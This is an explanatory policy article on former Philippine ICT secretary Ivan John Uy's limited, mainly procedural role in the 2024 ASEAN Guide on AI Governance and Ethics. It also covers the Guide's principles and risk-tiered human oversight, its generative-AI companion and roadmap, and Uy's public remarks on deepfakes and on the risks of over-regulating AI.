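# Ivan John Uy and the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

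## Who is Ivan John Uy, and what part did he play in the ASEAN digital ministers' meetings?

Ivan John Uy is a Filipino lawyer who served as the Philippine secretary of information and communications technology from 30 June 2022 to March 2025. He graduated from the University of the Philippines College of Law in 1988 and worked for the Philippine Supreme Court, first as a legal researcher and later as its chief information officer. In 2010 President Benigno Aquino III made him chairman of the Commission on Information and Communications Technology, where he oversaw planning for a national digital strategy for 2011 to 2016. The commission lasted until 2011. Uy returned to government when President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. picked him to head the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT). The presidential palace confirmed his resignation on 6 March 2025.

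The post made him one of the digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and, from February 2023 to February 2024, their chair. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the Guide), a voluntary document on the responsible use of artificial intelligence, was written over almost exactly the same period, and the ministers endorsed it on 2 February 2024. The public evidence indicates that Singapore, rather than Uy, did most of the work on it.

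### How ASEAN makes digital policy

ASEAN had ten member states when the ministers endorsed the Guide; Timor-Leste became the eleventh in 2025. The members decide by consensus, so a chair cannot push through a text that another government opposes. They also have no common parliament that could turn a text into law. Six months before the Guide came out, *ASEAN's New Dilemma* (Fong, 2023), a paper for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, concluded from this that any region-wide AI policy would consist of non-binding best practices.

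Working groups of officials from ASEAN member states handle single subjects in digital policy, such as data governance or online scams. The ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM) oversees these groups and prepares decisions for the yearly ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN). The ministers publish their results in a joint media statement, usually alongside a declaration. In these statements, ministers generally "endorse" or "adopt" a finished text, "welcome" work they approve of, whether or not it is complete, and "note" a report or a negotiation.

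Officials do much of the drafting before the ministers meet. The joint statement from the Singapore meeting of 1–2 February 2024 is marked "as of 31 January 2023" in its header (ASEAN, 2024). The year is clearly a typo for 2024, so the statement is dated the day before the meeting began.

The chairs of ASEAN and of its digital ministers' meetings both rotate every year, but on separate schedules. In 2024, Singapore chaired the digital ministers, while ASEAN's leaders held their October summits with China, India and the United States in Vientiane, the capital of Laos (ASEAN, 2025). In January 2026, when the Philippines chaired ASEAN, Viet Nam's minister of science and technology, Nguyen Manh Hung, chaired the digital ministers in Hanoi. ASEAN (2026) named Brunei's minister as vice-chair of that meeting and Brunei's capital as the venue for January 2027.

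Uy therefore chaired only the digital ministers' meetings. He had been out of office for most of a year when the Philippines took over the chairmanship of ASEAN itself, and the Philippine plan to offer the region a legal framework for AI was for that later chairmanship.

### Boracay, February 2023

Uy chaired the third ADGMIN on Boracay on 9 and 10 February 2023. His vice-chair was Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state from Singapore, which was next in line for the chair. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, hosts the joint statement online as *The 3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting and Related Meetings at the Philippines* (2023). In the statement's only paragraph on AI, the ministers welcomed the use of AI and blockchain, acknowledged a need for accompanying policies and regulations, noted that a study of the region's AI landscape was complete, and welcomed the development of the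 Guide during 2023.

The idea was older than Uy's term. In the Guide's introduction, ASEAN (2024) traces it to the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, the plan for the region's digital cooperation from 2021 to 2025. The plan's action 2.7 was to develop and adopt a regional policy with best-practice guidance on AI governance and ethics. Uy became secretary in the plan's second year. With Uy as chair, the ministers publicly set a year for this existing task.

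There is little sign that he made AI a theme of the meeting. According to Manila Bulletin's *ASEAN bats for sustainable digital future* (2023), he pushed for safe cyberspace, citizen-centric governance, digital inclusion and an innovation-driven economy. The newspaper listed AI governance separately, under "previous and ongoing initiatives", with contractual clauses for data transfers, broadband rules and a regional cyber-emergency team. It quotes Uy on the meeting's motto, synergy, which he explained as "a whole that is greater than the sum of its parts". ASEAN's *Boracay Digital Declaration* (2023), which the ministers adopted on the second day, commits them to better rural broadband, e-government, cooperation against cybercrime and digital tools against climate change, but does not mention AI. Two years later, several of the fourteen numbered commitments in ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration*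 (2025) were about AI.

The senior officials had met on the island from 6 to 8 February. According to *Philippines assumes Asean Digital Senior Officials Meeting chairmanship* (2023), an Inquirer report, Uy's undersecretary Jocelle Batapa-Sigue took over the chair of ADGSOM there from Myanmar, with Ian Mak of Singapore as her vice-chair. So for the following year Filipinos chaired both the ministers and the officials who prepared their decisions. Batapa-Sigue, rather than Uy, was probably the person in Manila best placed to influence the draft.

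Singapore, however, led the drafting. Reuters' *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023) cites three sources who said in June 2023 that Singapore was leading the talks, when the Philippines still had eight months left as chair. A spokesman for Singapore's communications ministry attributed the country's role to its upcoming turn as chair in 2024. By October, a confidential draft had been sent to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment, according to Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023).

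### Singapore, February 2024

Uy led the Philippine delegation to the fourth ADGMIN and gave the closing address of his chairmanship on 1 February 2024, handing over to Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue (2024) gives the fullest account of the Philippine side in a post on her website. She writes that Uy looked back on the four priorities from Boracay and on a project for women in digital work. On 2 February he thanked the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, for supporting a "smart village" on Sacol Island in Mindanao, and reported that the DICT had expanded its free public Wi-Fi programme by more than 400 percent. The next day he spoke at a forum on the flow of data across borders.

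At this meeting the ministers endorsed the Guide and welcomed its recommendation to set up a working group on AI under ADGSOM. In her post, Batapa-Sigue listed the endorsement first among the meeting's key outcomes. She did not describe any Philippine role in producing the Guide there, although she otherwise wrote generously about the Philippine chairmanship's achievements and named the members of the delegation.

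### Bangkok, January 2025

The fifth ADGMIN, on 16 and 17 January 2025, was Uy's last; he resigned seven weeks later. According to the Philippine Embassy in Bangkok's account of his visit (2025), he told the plenary session that the eGovPH app, a government services platform with more than 10 million users, was a way to reach people across an archipelago of more than 7,000 islands. He also credited the national cybersecurity plan for the country's improved standing in a United Nations security index. On the sidelines, he and his Thai counterpart, Prasert Jantararuangtong, signed a memorandum on digital cooperation in five areas, which include "emerging technologies" but not AI as a separate area.

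The embassy recorded no AI proposal from Uy. Its account is short and may be incomplete, but the embassy had every reason to include any proposal its own minister made. It did report that Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, urged ASEAN to lead in shaping global AI governance.

Other governments did raise AI in Bangkok. Viet Nam's minister argued for open-source AI, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam strengthens digital cooperation at ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025). The ministers also endorsed a project for a regional AI safety network, and Malaysia's digital ministry led the feasibility study and consultations that followed, according to Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem*. The ministers jointly welcomed the new AI working group and a generative AI companion to the Guide. Uy was party to these decisions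 in the same way as every other minister present.

### How much of the Guide is Uy's?

The main evidence for giving Uy a share of the credit comes from Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, who chaired the senior officials throughout the drafting and so was in a position to know. In a later essay on the same website, she writes that the Philippines "helped shape" the Guide, and she presents this as part of her work with Uy to give the country a voice on AI. But she doesn't identify any section that Philippine officials wrote, any amendment they won, or any meeting at which they argued for one. She also calls the document the "ASEAN Joint Guide", which is not its title.

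The line about the Guide is not the only loose attribution to Uy in her essay. Her list of what the DICT did on AI "under the leadership of former DICT Secretary Ivan John Uy" begins with a meeting on AI governance with 43 representatives of government, universities, business and civil society. The meeting was on 10 April 2025, five weeks after the palace confirmed that he had resigned. He may have initiated it, but the list is better read as a record of the department's work in those years than as evidence of what Uy himself did.

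Singapore's claim is more definite. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states in *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* that it led the Guide's development, in consultation with member states, foreign partners and industry. IMDA has as much interest in the credit as Batapa-Sigue has, but three sources told Reuters the same thing in mid-2023, before there was a finished document to take credit for.

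Singapore also features prominently in the Guide itself. The Guide's first example of an existing framework is Singapore's own Model AI Governance Framework, from 2020. Three of its six case studies are about Singaporean organisations: two public bodies and a health-technology start-up. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia pointed out this weighting in a client briefing published when the Guide came out, *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024), and contrasted it with the single case from the Philippines.

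That case is the only part of the guide that can be traced to the Philippines, and it comes from a private company. The Aboitiz Group, a conglomerate with interests in power, banking and food, describes how a management committee vets its AI projects and how it assesses risk before development and again before deployment. It is unclear whether the DICT put the company forward. Even if it did, providing an example for an annex is a modest contribution to the guide, whose principles and recommendations appear before the annex.

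Teo (2024), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting*, offers the best evidence for a Philippine role, though it is thin. She said Singapore had collaborated with its fellow member states on the Guide and thanked each of them for "strong support and contributions". Taken at face value, that includes the Philippines and makes Batapa-Sigue's claim true in a weak sense, since the Philippines contributed along with nine other countries. But in the same speech Teo credited individual countries with specific projects. She named Thailand for proposing a working group on online scams, Laos for a study of digital skills and foreign investment, and Indonesia for a project on rural supply chains. Thai officials first raised their proposal at Boracay under Batapa-Sigue's chairmanship, and the ministers welcomed the new group a year later. No comparable record connects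 the Philippines to the Guide.

ASEAN negotiates in private, so Philippine comments on the draft guide could have mattered without being made public. The officials who spoke to Reuters in 2023 declined to describe the draft, citing the confidentiality of the process. Minutes of that year's senior officials' meetings would show whether the comments mattered. Without them, Uy can be personally credited only with a procedural role. He presided when the ministers welcomed the work on the guide, held the chair while Singapore led the drafting, and headed the Philippine delegation when the ministers endorsed the finished guide.

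## What does the ASEAN Guide ask of companies and governments?

The Guide is mainly a handbook for organisations that build or use AI, with two shorter chapters of recommendations for governments. It covers "traditional AI" in commercial, non-military or dual-use (both civilian and military) applications. Traditional AI here means systems that classify, predict or recommend, such as credit scoring, unlike generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The Guide still touches on generative AI, since one of its six case studies describes how Singapore's government vets products that its agencies build on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

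ASEAN distinguishes between developers, who design or produce AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Most of the guide's advice is for deployers. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool should therefore check it for bias and errors, even though another company wrote the code.

The Guide is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. ASEAN recommends that member states, developers and deployers apply it, but says that nothing in it changes anyone's rights or obligations under national law.

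### The seven principles

The ASEAN Guide draws on earlier international texts, including UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. Its principles are familiar from such documents, but the practical steps under each are more specific.

| Principle | What ASEAN asks of companies |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI is in use, what data it uses and what part it plays in a decision. Explain its reasoning in terms they can follow. |
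| Fairness and equity | Train systems on diverse, representative data. Test regularly for bias and correct it. |
| Security and safety | Assess risks before launch. Make sure a person can step in or the system can shut down safely. Protect it against attacks such as tampering with training data. |
| Human-centricity | Design for people's benefit. Avoid "dark patterns", which trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. Consider the effect on jobs. |
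| Privacy and data governance | Follow data protection law. Obtain consent or have another legal basis for using personal data, and collect no more than necessary. |
| Accountability and integrity | Take responsibility for the system's decisions. Assign clear roles, and record and correct errors. |
| Robustness and reliability | Test the system under varied conditions, including unexpected or faulty input. |

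ASEAN allows exceptions where a principle would be impractical or harmful. A bank doesn't have to reveal how its fraud detection works, since criminals could use the information to get around it. If a model's workings are hard to explain, a company can explain the model's results instead. One suggested wording for a rejected borrower is "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

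### The four parts of the framework

The Guide's governance framework begins with a company's internal structures. ASEAN suggests a committee, with members from fields such as law, ethics and technology, to set standards and review the riskier projects. Singapore's government uses a similar arrangement for its language-model products. Teams may experiment freely among themselves, but they need a central group's approval before they test a product on outsiders, and again before full release. ASEAN accepts that a dedicated committee may be too much for a small company, which can instead concentrate on managing the risks.

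The second part is a method for deciding how closely people should control a system. The deployer estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Relevant factors include the effect on people's livelihoods, whether anyone could reverse the harm, and whether human intervention is feasible at all. In high-speed trading, for example, nobody could approve each decision in time. The deployer then chooses one of three arrangements:

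- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system makes a recommendation and a person decides, as when a doctor considers an AI prediction before making a diagnosis.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** the system acts while a person supervises and can take over, as in a partly self-driving car.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts with no option of human override, as when a shopping site recommends products.

Systems with a low probability and severity of harm can run with minimal human involvement, while those that score high on both should generally have a human in the loop. The guide is less clear about cases in between. It describes a medium tier that needs either full or supervisory human control, but defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability. Read literally, that definition puts three of the four boxes in the guide's two-by-two grid in the high tier and the fourth in the minimal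 tier, leaving none for medium. The guide also sets no numerical thresholds, because it leaves the definition of harm to each sector. Two careful companies could therefore assess the same product and choose different levels of human involvement.

The third part, operations management, covers five stages: defining the problem, preparing data, building the model, analysing the results, and deployment and monitoring. The advice on data is the most detailed. ASEAN warns, for instance, of proxy bias, where a company removes race from its data but keeps something that correlates with race. It advises companies not to base decisions on characteristics such as gender and ethnicity, but to use them to check whether the results are unfair. After launch, companies should watch for declining performance as conditions change. The Indonesian platform Gojek, one of the case studies, tests its models against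 fixed benchmarks before release and then tracks their accuracy in use.

The last part covers communication with customers, employees and others the system affects. Companies should disclose their use of AI and provide a channel for questions and complaints. If a fully automated decision may significantly affect someone, ASEAN considers it reasonable to offer human review. Companies decide whether to let people opt out, and can weigh the risk to those people against the cost of running a parallel system. Deployers that buy their systems can use the contract to require the developer to supply the information they need.

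An annex contains a 39-question risk assessment, which ASEAN adapted from a guide by Singapore's data protection commission. Almost every piece of advice beside the questions begins with the word "consider", so a company could complete the assessment honestly without changing anything.

### An illustration: screening job applicants in Manila and Singapore

A hypothetical company with offices in Manila and Singapore buys software that scores job applicants and ranks them for its recruiters. The company is the deployer, and the software vendor is the developer. ASEAN mentions résumé screening as a use of AI that could perpetuate discrimination.

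The company first assesses the risk. A wrong score can keep someone from getting a job, and the harm is hard to undo once the company has hired someone else. The probability of a wrong score depends partly on the training data. Software trained mostly on Singaporean applications may misjudge degrees and job titles from the Philippines. The company therefore treats the system as high-risk and keeps a human in the loop, with a recruiter making the final decision after seeing the software's recommendation.

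However, the recruiter has to actually make the decision. If 1,000 people apply and recruiters open only the 50 highest-ranked applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 950 by itself. To keep control of the decision, recruiters would also have to look at lower-ranked applications and understand the scores well enough to overrule them. ASEAN warns about "rubber stamping", where people get so used to approving a system's output that they miss its mistakes.

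Before launch, the company compares the scores of men and women, and of different ethnic groups, in each city. It tells applicants that it uses AI and lets those it rejects ask for a human review. It can use much of the same procedure and paperwork in both offices, the kind of cross-border compatibility ASEAN wants to encourage.

National law still decides what the company may do. ASEAN lists the Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012 and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 among the region's data protection laws, but does not explain their requirements. The company has to check under each law whether it may use applicants' data in this way, what it must tell them, and whether it may send their files from Manila to Singapore. It also has to check each country's employment law. Following the Guide is no defence if the company breaks any of these laws. A rejected applicant in Manila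 who asks for a human review and does not get one has no claim under the Guide, and would need to find a right to a review in Philippine law.

### Recommendations for governments

ASEAN makes five recommendations to national governments: train workers, support AI start-ups, invest in research, help businesses adopt tools for testing and documenting AI, and teach the public about its risks and benefits. The more specific suggestions include opening up government data, offering grants, and creating "sandboxes" where researchers can try out products under official supervision. None of the five recommendations is to pass an AI law or set up an AI regulator.

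The Guide also recommends that ASEAN as a whole set up a working group on AI governance, adapt the Guide to generative AI, and compile examples of organisations that put it into practice.

Officials set up the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI) in Phnom Penh in March 2024, a month after the ministers endorsed the Guide. The ministers widened its mandate in January 2025. IMDA, the Singaporean regulator that chairs the group, says the group's mission is to lead and coordinate all of ASEAN's vital AI initiatives. The group develops regional frameworks, conducts research and runs workshops. It held its fifth meeting in September 2025.

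IMDA's description may overstate the group's reach. According to the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, a chapter in a review of the region's digital trade, ASEAN's committee on science, technology and innovation is responsible for consolidating AI initiatives. The OECD describes a narrower role for the working group, on issues such as algorithmic transparency and generative AI.

### The Expanded Guide and the Roadmap

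The working group led the drafting of a companion on generative AI, the Expanded Guide, which ASEAN (2025) published at the ministers' meeting in Bangkok. It deals with six risks that the original Guide had already listed:

- **Mistakes and anthropomorphism:** errors that sound fluent and human, such as wrong medical advice.
- **Inaccurate responses and disinformation:** false claims that mislead the public and erode trust in reliable sources.
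- **Deepfakes, impersonation, fraud and other malicious activities:** for example, phishing emails without the usual spelling mistakes.
- **Infringement of intellectual property:** training on copyrighted work without a legal basis, or output that too closely resembles an existing work.
- **Loss of privacy and confidentiality:** models that reproduce personal data from their training, or employees who type company secrets into a chatbot.
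- **Embedded biases:** output that repeats stereotypes from the training data.

Unlike the original Guide, the Expanded Guide is for policymakers, and its recommendations are for ASEAN as a body rather than for national governments. They cover nine "areas for ASEAN to explore", including accountability, incident reporting, testing and ways to identify AI-made content. Members could, for instance, agree on how model makers, cloud providers and users should share responsibility, or on what counts as an AI incident. Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* that adoption is again voluntary.

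A short section covers the risks of more advanced AI, including help with building weapons, loss of human control, and systems that pursue goals harmful to people. ASEAN treated these as matters for future consideration. It cited a broad consensus that the technology of the time did not pose a risk of loss of control, an assessment that is now almost two years old.

The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025–2030), funded by the United States Agency for International Development, is more of a work plan for governments. It sets out a method for each government to assess its own country against 40 criteria, in four groups of ten that cover governance, human-centricity, risk management and work with stakeholders. Each criterion is worth up to three points, for a maximum of 30 per group. A country is "emerging" in a group with up to 10 points, "promising" with 11 to 20 and "advanced" with 21 or more.

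The suggested actions depend on the tier. Emerging countries should write a national AI strategy and choose an agency to carry it out. Promising ones should give that agency the power to coordinate policy, and set up a sandbox. Advanced ones should keep their frameworks up to date and develop rules to protect vulnerable groups. There are also eight regional priorities, including training officials, improving digital infrastructure and building secure platforms for sharing data. ASEAN stresses that the timetable is not an obligation. It also chose not to publish members' scores, to avoid ranking them, so outsiders cannot use the Roadmap to see which governments are behind.

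### Is voluntary guidance enough?

Fong (2024) assessed the Guide in *From Paper to Practice* four months after its endorsement. She warned that its voluntary approach, which gives companies and governments flexibility, could also make it ineffective. Companies that are already careful are probably the most likely to follow voluntary advice.

Even companies willing to follow the Guide may struggle to do so. Compliance tends to cost small firms more per employee, so Fong feared that the Guide could widen the gap between them and larger competitors. Specialists are also scarce. In one survey she cited, 41 percent of open privacy positions took more than three months to fill. She also noted that the Guide focuses mostly on preventing harm, and called for more attention to legal remedies for victims, for instance through changes to copyright law.

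Even so, Fong thought a light approach suited the region better than a law like the European Union's AI Act. Besides the lack of a common parliament, she pointed to large differences between the members' institutions. In the World Bank data she uses, the high-income members are on average at the 89th percentile worldwide for the rule of law, while Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam are all below the 50th. Brunei and Laos also had no AI governance policy in mid-2024, whereas Thailand was already working on mandatory standards. A rule strict enough to matter in Singapore might be unenforceable in Myanmar. The Roadmap, which drew on conversations with AI experts in the region, similarly concluded that top-down approaches seldom work there.

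This is a strong argument against a single binding law for all members, but a weaker defence of the Guide as it stands, because there are options in between. ASEAN could keep the Guide voluntary but ask governments to report each year on how they use it, or encourage companies to publish their risk assessments. Fong suggests introducing safeguards in stages, according to risk, with stricter ones where they would do the most good. She also supports legislation against crimes that involve AI.

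### Who uses the Guide?

ASEAN governments have been active in AI policy since 2024, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the Guide. By December 2025, six of the ten members the OECD reviewed had an AI strategy. All six had published their first strategy or roadmap before the Guide came out, so the existence of these strategies is little evidence of its influence.

Brunei is the most promising case. It had no AI governance policy when Fong did her research, but later published a voluntary national guide with almost the same title as ASEAN's. The OECD describes the Brunei guide's principles as aligned with ASEAN discussions. A regional guide is probably most useful to a small country that has not yet written its own.

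National policies have continued to diverge. In May 2025, *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a policy brief from the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), still listed fragmented policy as a barrier to inclusive growth, despite the Guide. That December, Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia to pass an AI law, which takes effect in phases from March 2026, according to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia*. The OECD says the EU's AI Act inspired the law. Vietnam has since added an ethics framework that binds state agencies and public service providers, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Member States Advance National AI Ethics and Sectoral Guidance* (2026). Singapore still relies mainly on voluntary frameworks, so a company that operates in both countries faces an AI law in one and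 mostly guidance in the other. The Guide cannot remove that difference because it is voluntary.

There is less evidence about companies. ASEAN (2024) reported that more than 650 people joined a dialogue to promote the Guide, with Microsoft as a partner. In a survey at the event, 85 percent of participants said they had used AI in their organisations, and 47 percent were more concerned than excited about generative AI. These results show interest in AI, but not whether anyone had applied the Guide.

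The case studies in the original Guide describe what organisations were doing before it came out. One of them, the Singaporean health start-up UCARE.AI, had modelled its practices on Singapore's own framework. The Expanded Guide features the consultancy Accenture, which has trained more than 750,000 employees under its own responsible AI programme. Neither example shows a company changing its practices because of the Guide, and it is unclear how many have.

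## What did Uy say about AI rules across borders?

Uy does not appear to have publicly called for harmonised ASEAN rules on AI in general. He came closest in August 2024, when he agreed with an interviewer that countries should tackle deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) regionally. His views on wider AI rules must be inferred from that interview, his support for cross-border data flows, remarks he made in Manila in January 2025 and the joint texts he backed as a minister.

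### Singapore and Seoul, early 2024

On 3 February 2024, the day after the digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide, Uy spoke in Singapore at a ministerial session on "Data Free Flow with Trust". This is the idea, backed by Japan, that data should move freely across borders as long as privacy and security are protected. His undersecretary, Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, said he called the idea pivotal for digital infrastructure, e-government and the digital economy in the Philippines. He also promoted a DICT programme that uses real-time data to help investors in the country's "digital cities".

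Her account also mentions the need for a "harmonized approach" to data management, where governments' separate policies had created a patchwork. She uses the phrase to describe the session as a whole, not to report a call by Uy for common AI rules. The participants discussed common principles and compatible tools for transferring data, rather than a single data law.

Uy spoke about AI in Seoul on 18 March, at a ministerial conference of the Summit for Democracy. The Philippine Embassy in Seoul (2024) quotes him as saying democracies must align technologies such as AI with "human values, ethics, and principles". He wanted help from international partners to limit AI's disruptive effects on the Philippine elections of May 2025, and looked forward to the AI summit that Seoul was about to host.

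He returned for that summit on 22 May and urged governments to "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity", according to *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a post on Batapa-Sigue's website. The ministers' joint text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union recognised their role in setting up frameworks for the risks of the most advanced AI "in our respective jurisdictions", which leaves the rules to each country. The "interoperability" they aimed for was in the work of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Of ASEAN's members at the time, only Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore took part.

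Batapa-Sigue had been clearer about what the department wanted from such summits. Before the first one, in Britain in November 2023, she said the DICT hoped to help develop "coherent and clear standards and metrics" through Uy's participation, according to British Embassy Manila's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*. This was her account of the department's aims, not Uy's, and such standards and metrics would be much less than a common law.

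### The deepfake interview, August 2024

Uy made his most detailed comments on cross-border rules in a palace interview, which the Presidential Communications Office's *Malacañang Insider* gives in full. The interview took place on 5 August 2024, according to Manila Bulletin's *DICT warns vs use of AI, deepfake technology in 2025 polls* (2024).

The host, Daphne Oseña-Paez, asked whether any laws reached across borders when a deepfake came from abroad. Uy replied that treaties could do this. He considered the international agreement on child pornography "very effective" because it dealt with jurisdiction and with criminals who hide in other countries. He said there was nothing like it yet for deepfakes or misinformation, but that ASEAN, the EU and the United Nations were discussing the problem. Oseña-Paez took this to mean action by region rather than country by country, and he agreed, saying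 "it has to because it is cross-jurisdictional".

This argument supports regional rules, but only narrowly. The discussion was about social media platforms' responsibility for deepfakes and misinformation. Uy did not extend the argument to biased lending software, for example, or to most of what the ASEAN Guide covers.

Uy wanted more legislation in the Philippines. He said adults targeted by deepfakes could probably rely only on defamation law, because the existing statute on sexual abuse material protected minors. He preferred one comprehensive law on online harm, which he said Singapore had, to separate laws on scams, misinformation and deepfakes, because courts interpret criminal statutes narrowly and a law against one technique may not cover the next. He also wanted penalties for platforms that enable harm, like those banks face for facilitating money laundering. His department had already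 asked for legislation that February, when another undersecretary, Jeffrey Ian Dy, urged the House to regulate the use of AI in "misleading videos", as Porcalla (2024) reported in the Philippine Star.

By October, Uy was emphasising cooperation with companies. In ABS-CBN's *Philippines working with AI providers to root out deepfakes* (2024), he said that AI providers, including OpenAI and Google, were consulting individual governments and "the international community". He suggested watermarking AI-generated videos so viewers would know what they were. That would help with deepfakes made on cooperative companies' platforms, but a forger could choose a tool that adds no watermark.

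Uy made those comments on the sidelines of a cybersecurity conference in Singapore, where he also sat on a panel about regulating the technology industry, according to Solano of PhilSTAR Tech. His remarks on the panel do not seem to be on the public record, though they are one of the likelier places to find a clearer statement on regional rules.

### The warning against too much law

In December 2024, Uy told a DICT workshop in Quezon City that AI was predicted to surpass human intelligence within a decade. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue's website quotes him as saying that the country had to learn to "handle the technology before the technology handles us". According to the same account, he saw a need for policies, guidelines and safeguards but did not specify which should be binding.

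Uy made his best-known remarks on AI regulation at a press forum in Manila on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks after his last ASEAN ministers' meeting. The House was considering a bill on deepfakes at the time. "Over-legislation can stymie innovation", Uy said, according to the Inquirer's *DICT chief: AI regulation must balance innovation, governance* (2025). He advised looking at "how the rest of the world is addressing this", since AI was not only a Philippine issue. He said the country should not "overregulate so much that it destroys our opportunities to utilize this technology", but needed governance policies to ensure people used AI safely and ethically.

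He made a similar point about the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI by 96 experts, which came out around the same time. SAMENA Trends (2025), a telecoms trade magazine, paraphrases him as saying that responsible AI depends on a fine balance between maximising the technology's capabilities and ensuring its safety. The magazine took the article from Batapa-Sigue's website.

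Batapa-Sigue repeated Uy's caution about "over-regulation" that February (Ronda, 2025, *DICT leads creation of AI regulations*). She also called for a "harmonized" framework, meaning a national one under central leadership. So neither of the two prominent uses of the word associated with Uy refers to ASEAN rules on AI.

### How well does his argument hold up?

Uy never set out a full argument, but his remarks suggest that Philippine rules should fit those elsewhere because AI crosses borders, and that too much law would deny a developing country the chance to benefit from the technology.

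The first step mixes the claim that AI is a problem everywhere with the claim that its harms cross borders. In Manila, Uy said that AI was an issue "all over the world", but so are traffic accidents, which countries manage under their own laws. A worldwide problem is a reason to learn from other governments, but not necessarily to coordinate with them. His August point was stronger. A deepfake made in one country can do damage in another, where the police cannot reach the person who made it, so governments do need to coordinate.

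Uy also did not make clear which rules the Philippines should fit in with. He praised Singapore's law on online harm and spoke approvingly of Malaysia's new licensing requirement for large social media platforms, but he did not name a model for AI in general. A lawmaker who followed his advice and looked abroad could choose either the EU's AI Act or Singapore's voluntary approach.

The last step rests on a real economic interest. After President Marcos met technology companies in San Francisco in November 2023, Uy said that the Philippines, as a leading outsourcing country, needed an "AI-enabled" workforce, according to RTVM (2023), the presidential broadcaster. The industry had 1.57 million workers that year and contributed 7.4 percent of GDP, according to *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, an opinion piece for the Inquirer (Ferrer, 2026). But Uy gave no example of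 a country that had lost such opportunities because of a law. Having fewer Philippine rules also might not help these companies much. A call centre in Manila that serves European customers may have to meet European requirements whatever the Philippine Congress does. Such a company would probably benefit more from compatible rules than from light ones.

### Principles, compatible rules or a common law?

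Harmonisation can mean agreeing on shared principles, making national rules compatible (interoperability) or adopting one common law. Uy's remarks clearly support shared principles. He spoke in Seoul of common values and backed ministerial texts built on them, including the ASEAN Guide. However, consensus texts are weak evidence of what any one minister wanted.

The evidence that Uy favoured interoperability is reasonable but indirect. Interoperability is close to what he endorsed for data, and it fits his advice to look at other countries' rules. It also fits his worry about lost opportunities, since companies may not bother to adapt their products to unusual rules in a mid-sized market. The Roadmap that ASEAN (2025) published in his last weeks in office likewise combined a "regionally concerted approach" with room for each country's needs and capabilities. But the clearest Philippine statement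 in favour of interoperability is Batapa-Sigue's, written months after Uy had left office. In *AI Governance with Purpose* (2025), on her website, she describes the ASEAN Guide as promoting "interoperability of standards".

Uy supported common binding rules only against online abuse, where he saw the child pornography treaty as a model. Reuters' *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, house speaker says* (2024) reported that House Speaker Martin Romualdez offered a legal framework for AI as a "gift" to ASEAN in January 2024. Uy is not known to have made a similar offer. His warning against over-legislation suggests he would have been wary of a broad regional law, but he did not comment on the idea directly.

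### When should guidance become law?

Uy did not say. "Balance" is not a useful test, because both sides of the debate favour it. Representative Benitez, who has introduced a broad AI bill in the House, also says "We should not stifle innovation", according to Negros Now Daily's *Benitez pushes balanced AI regulation*.

Batapa-Sigue offered a more usable answer in *Advancing AI Governance in the Philippines*, published on her website in March 2025. She wrote that high-risk uses, such as facial recognition in public places, need strict oversight, while low-risk ones, such as automated chatbots, call for more flexible rules. Uy may well have agreed, but there is no record of him making that distinction.

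Uy asked for a new law in August but warned against too much law in January, perhaps because he wanted to punish harmful conduct online, whatever the technology, but regulate the development and use of AI more lightly. He had also complained in August that the country already had too many laws to track and enforce easily. The deepfake bill before the House in January was the kind of single-issue measure he had argued against, so by "over-legislation" he may have meant too many separate laws as well as too much strictness. The best place to check would be the formal positions on AI bills that the DICT submitted to Congress, which Batapa-Sigue mentions in her 2025 essay.

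Even on this reading, a gap remains, because much of the harm AI can do is not online crime. A law on online harm would probably not cover biased recruitment software, for example, which involves no scam or deepfake. The Inquirer's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, from June 2026, notes that AI already affects Filipinos in hiring, credit scoring and public services.

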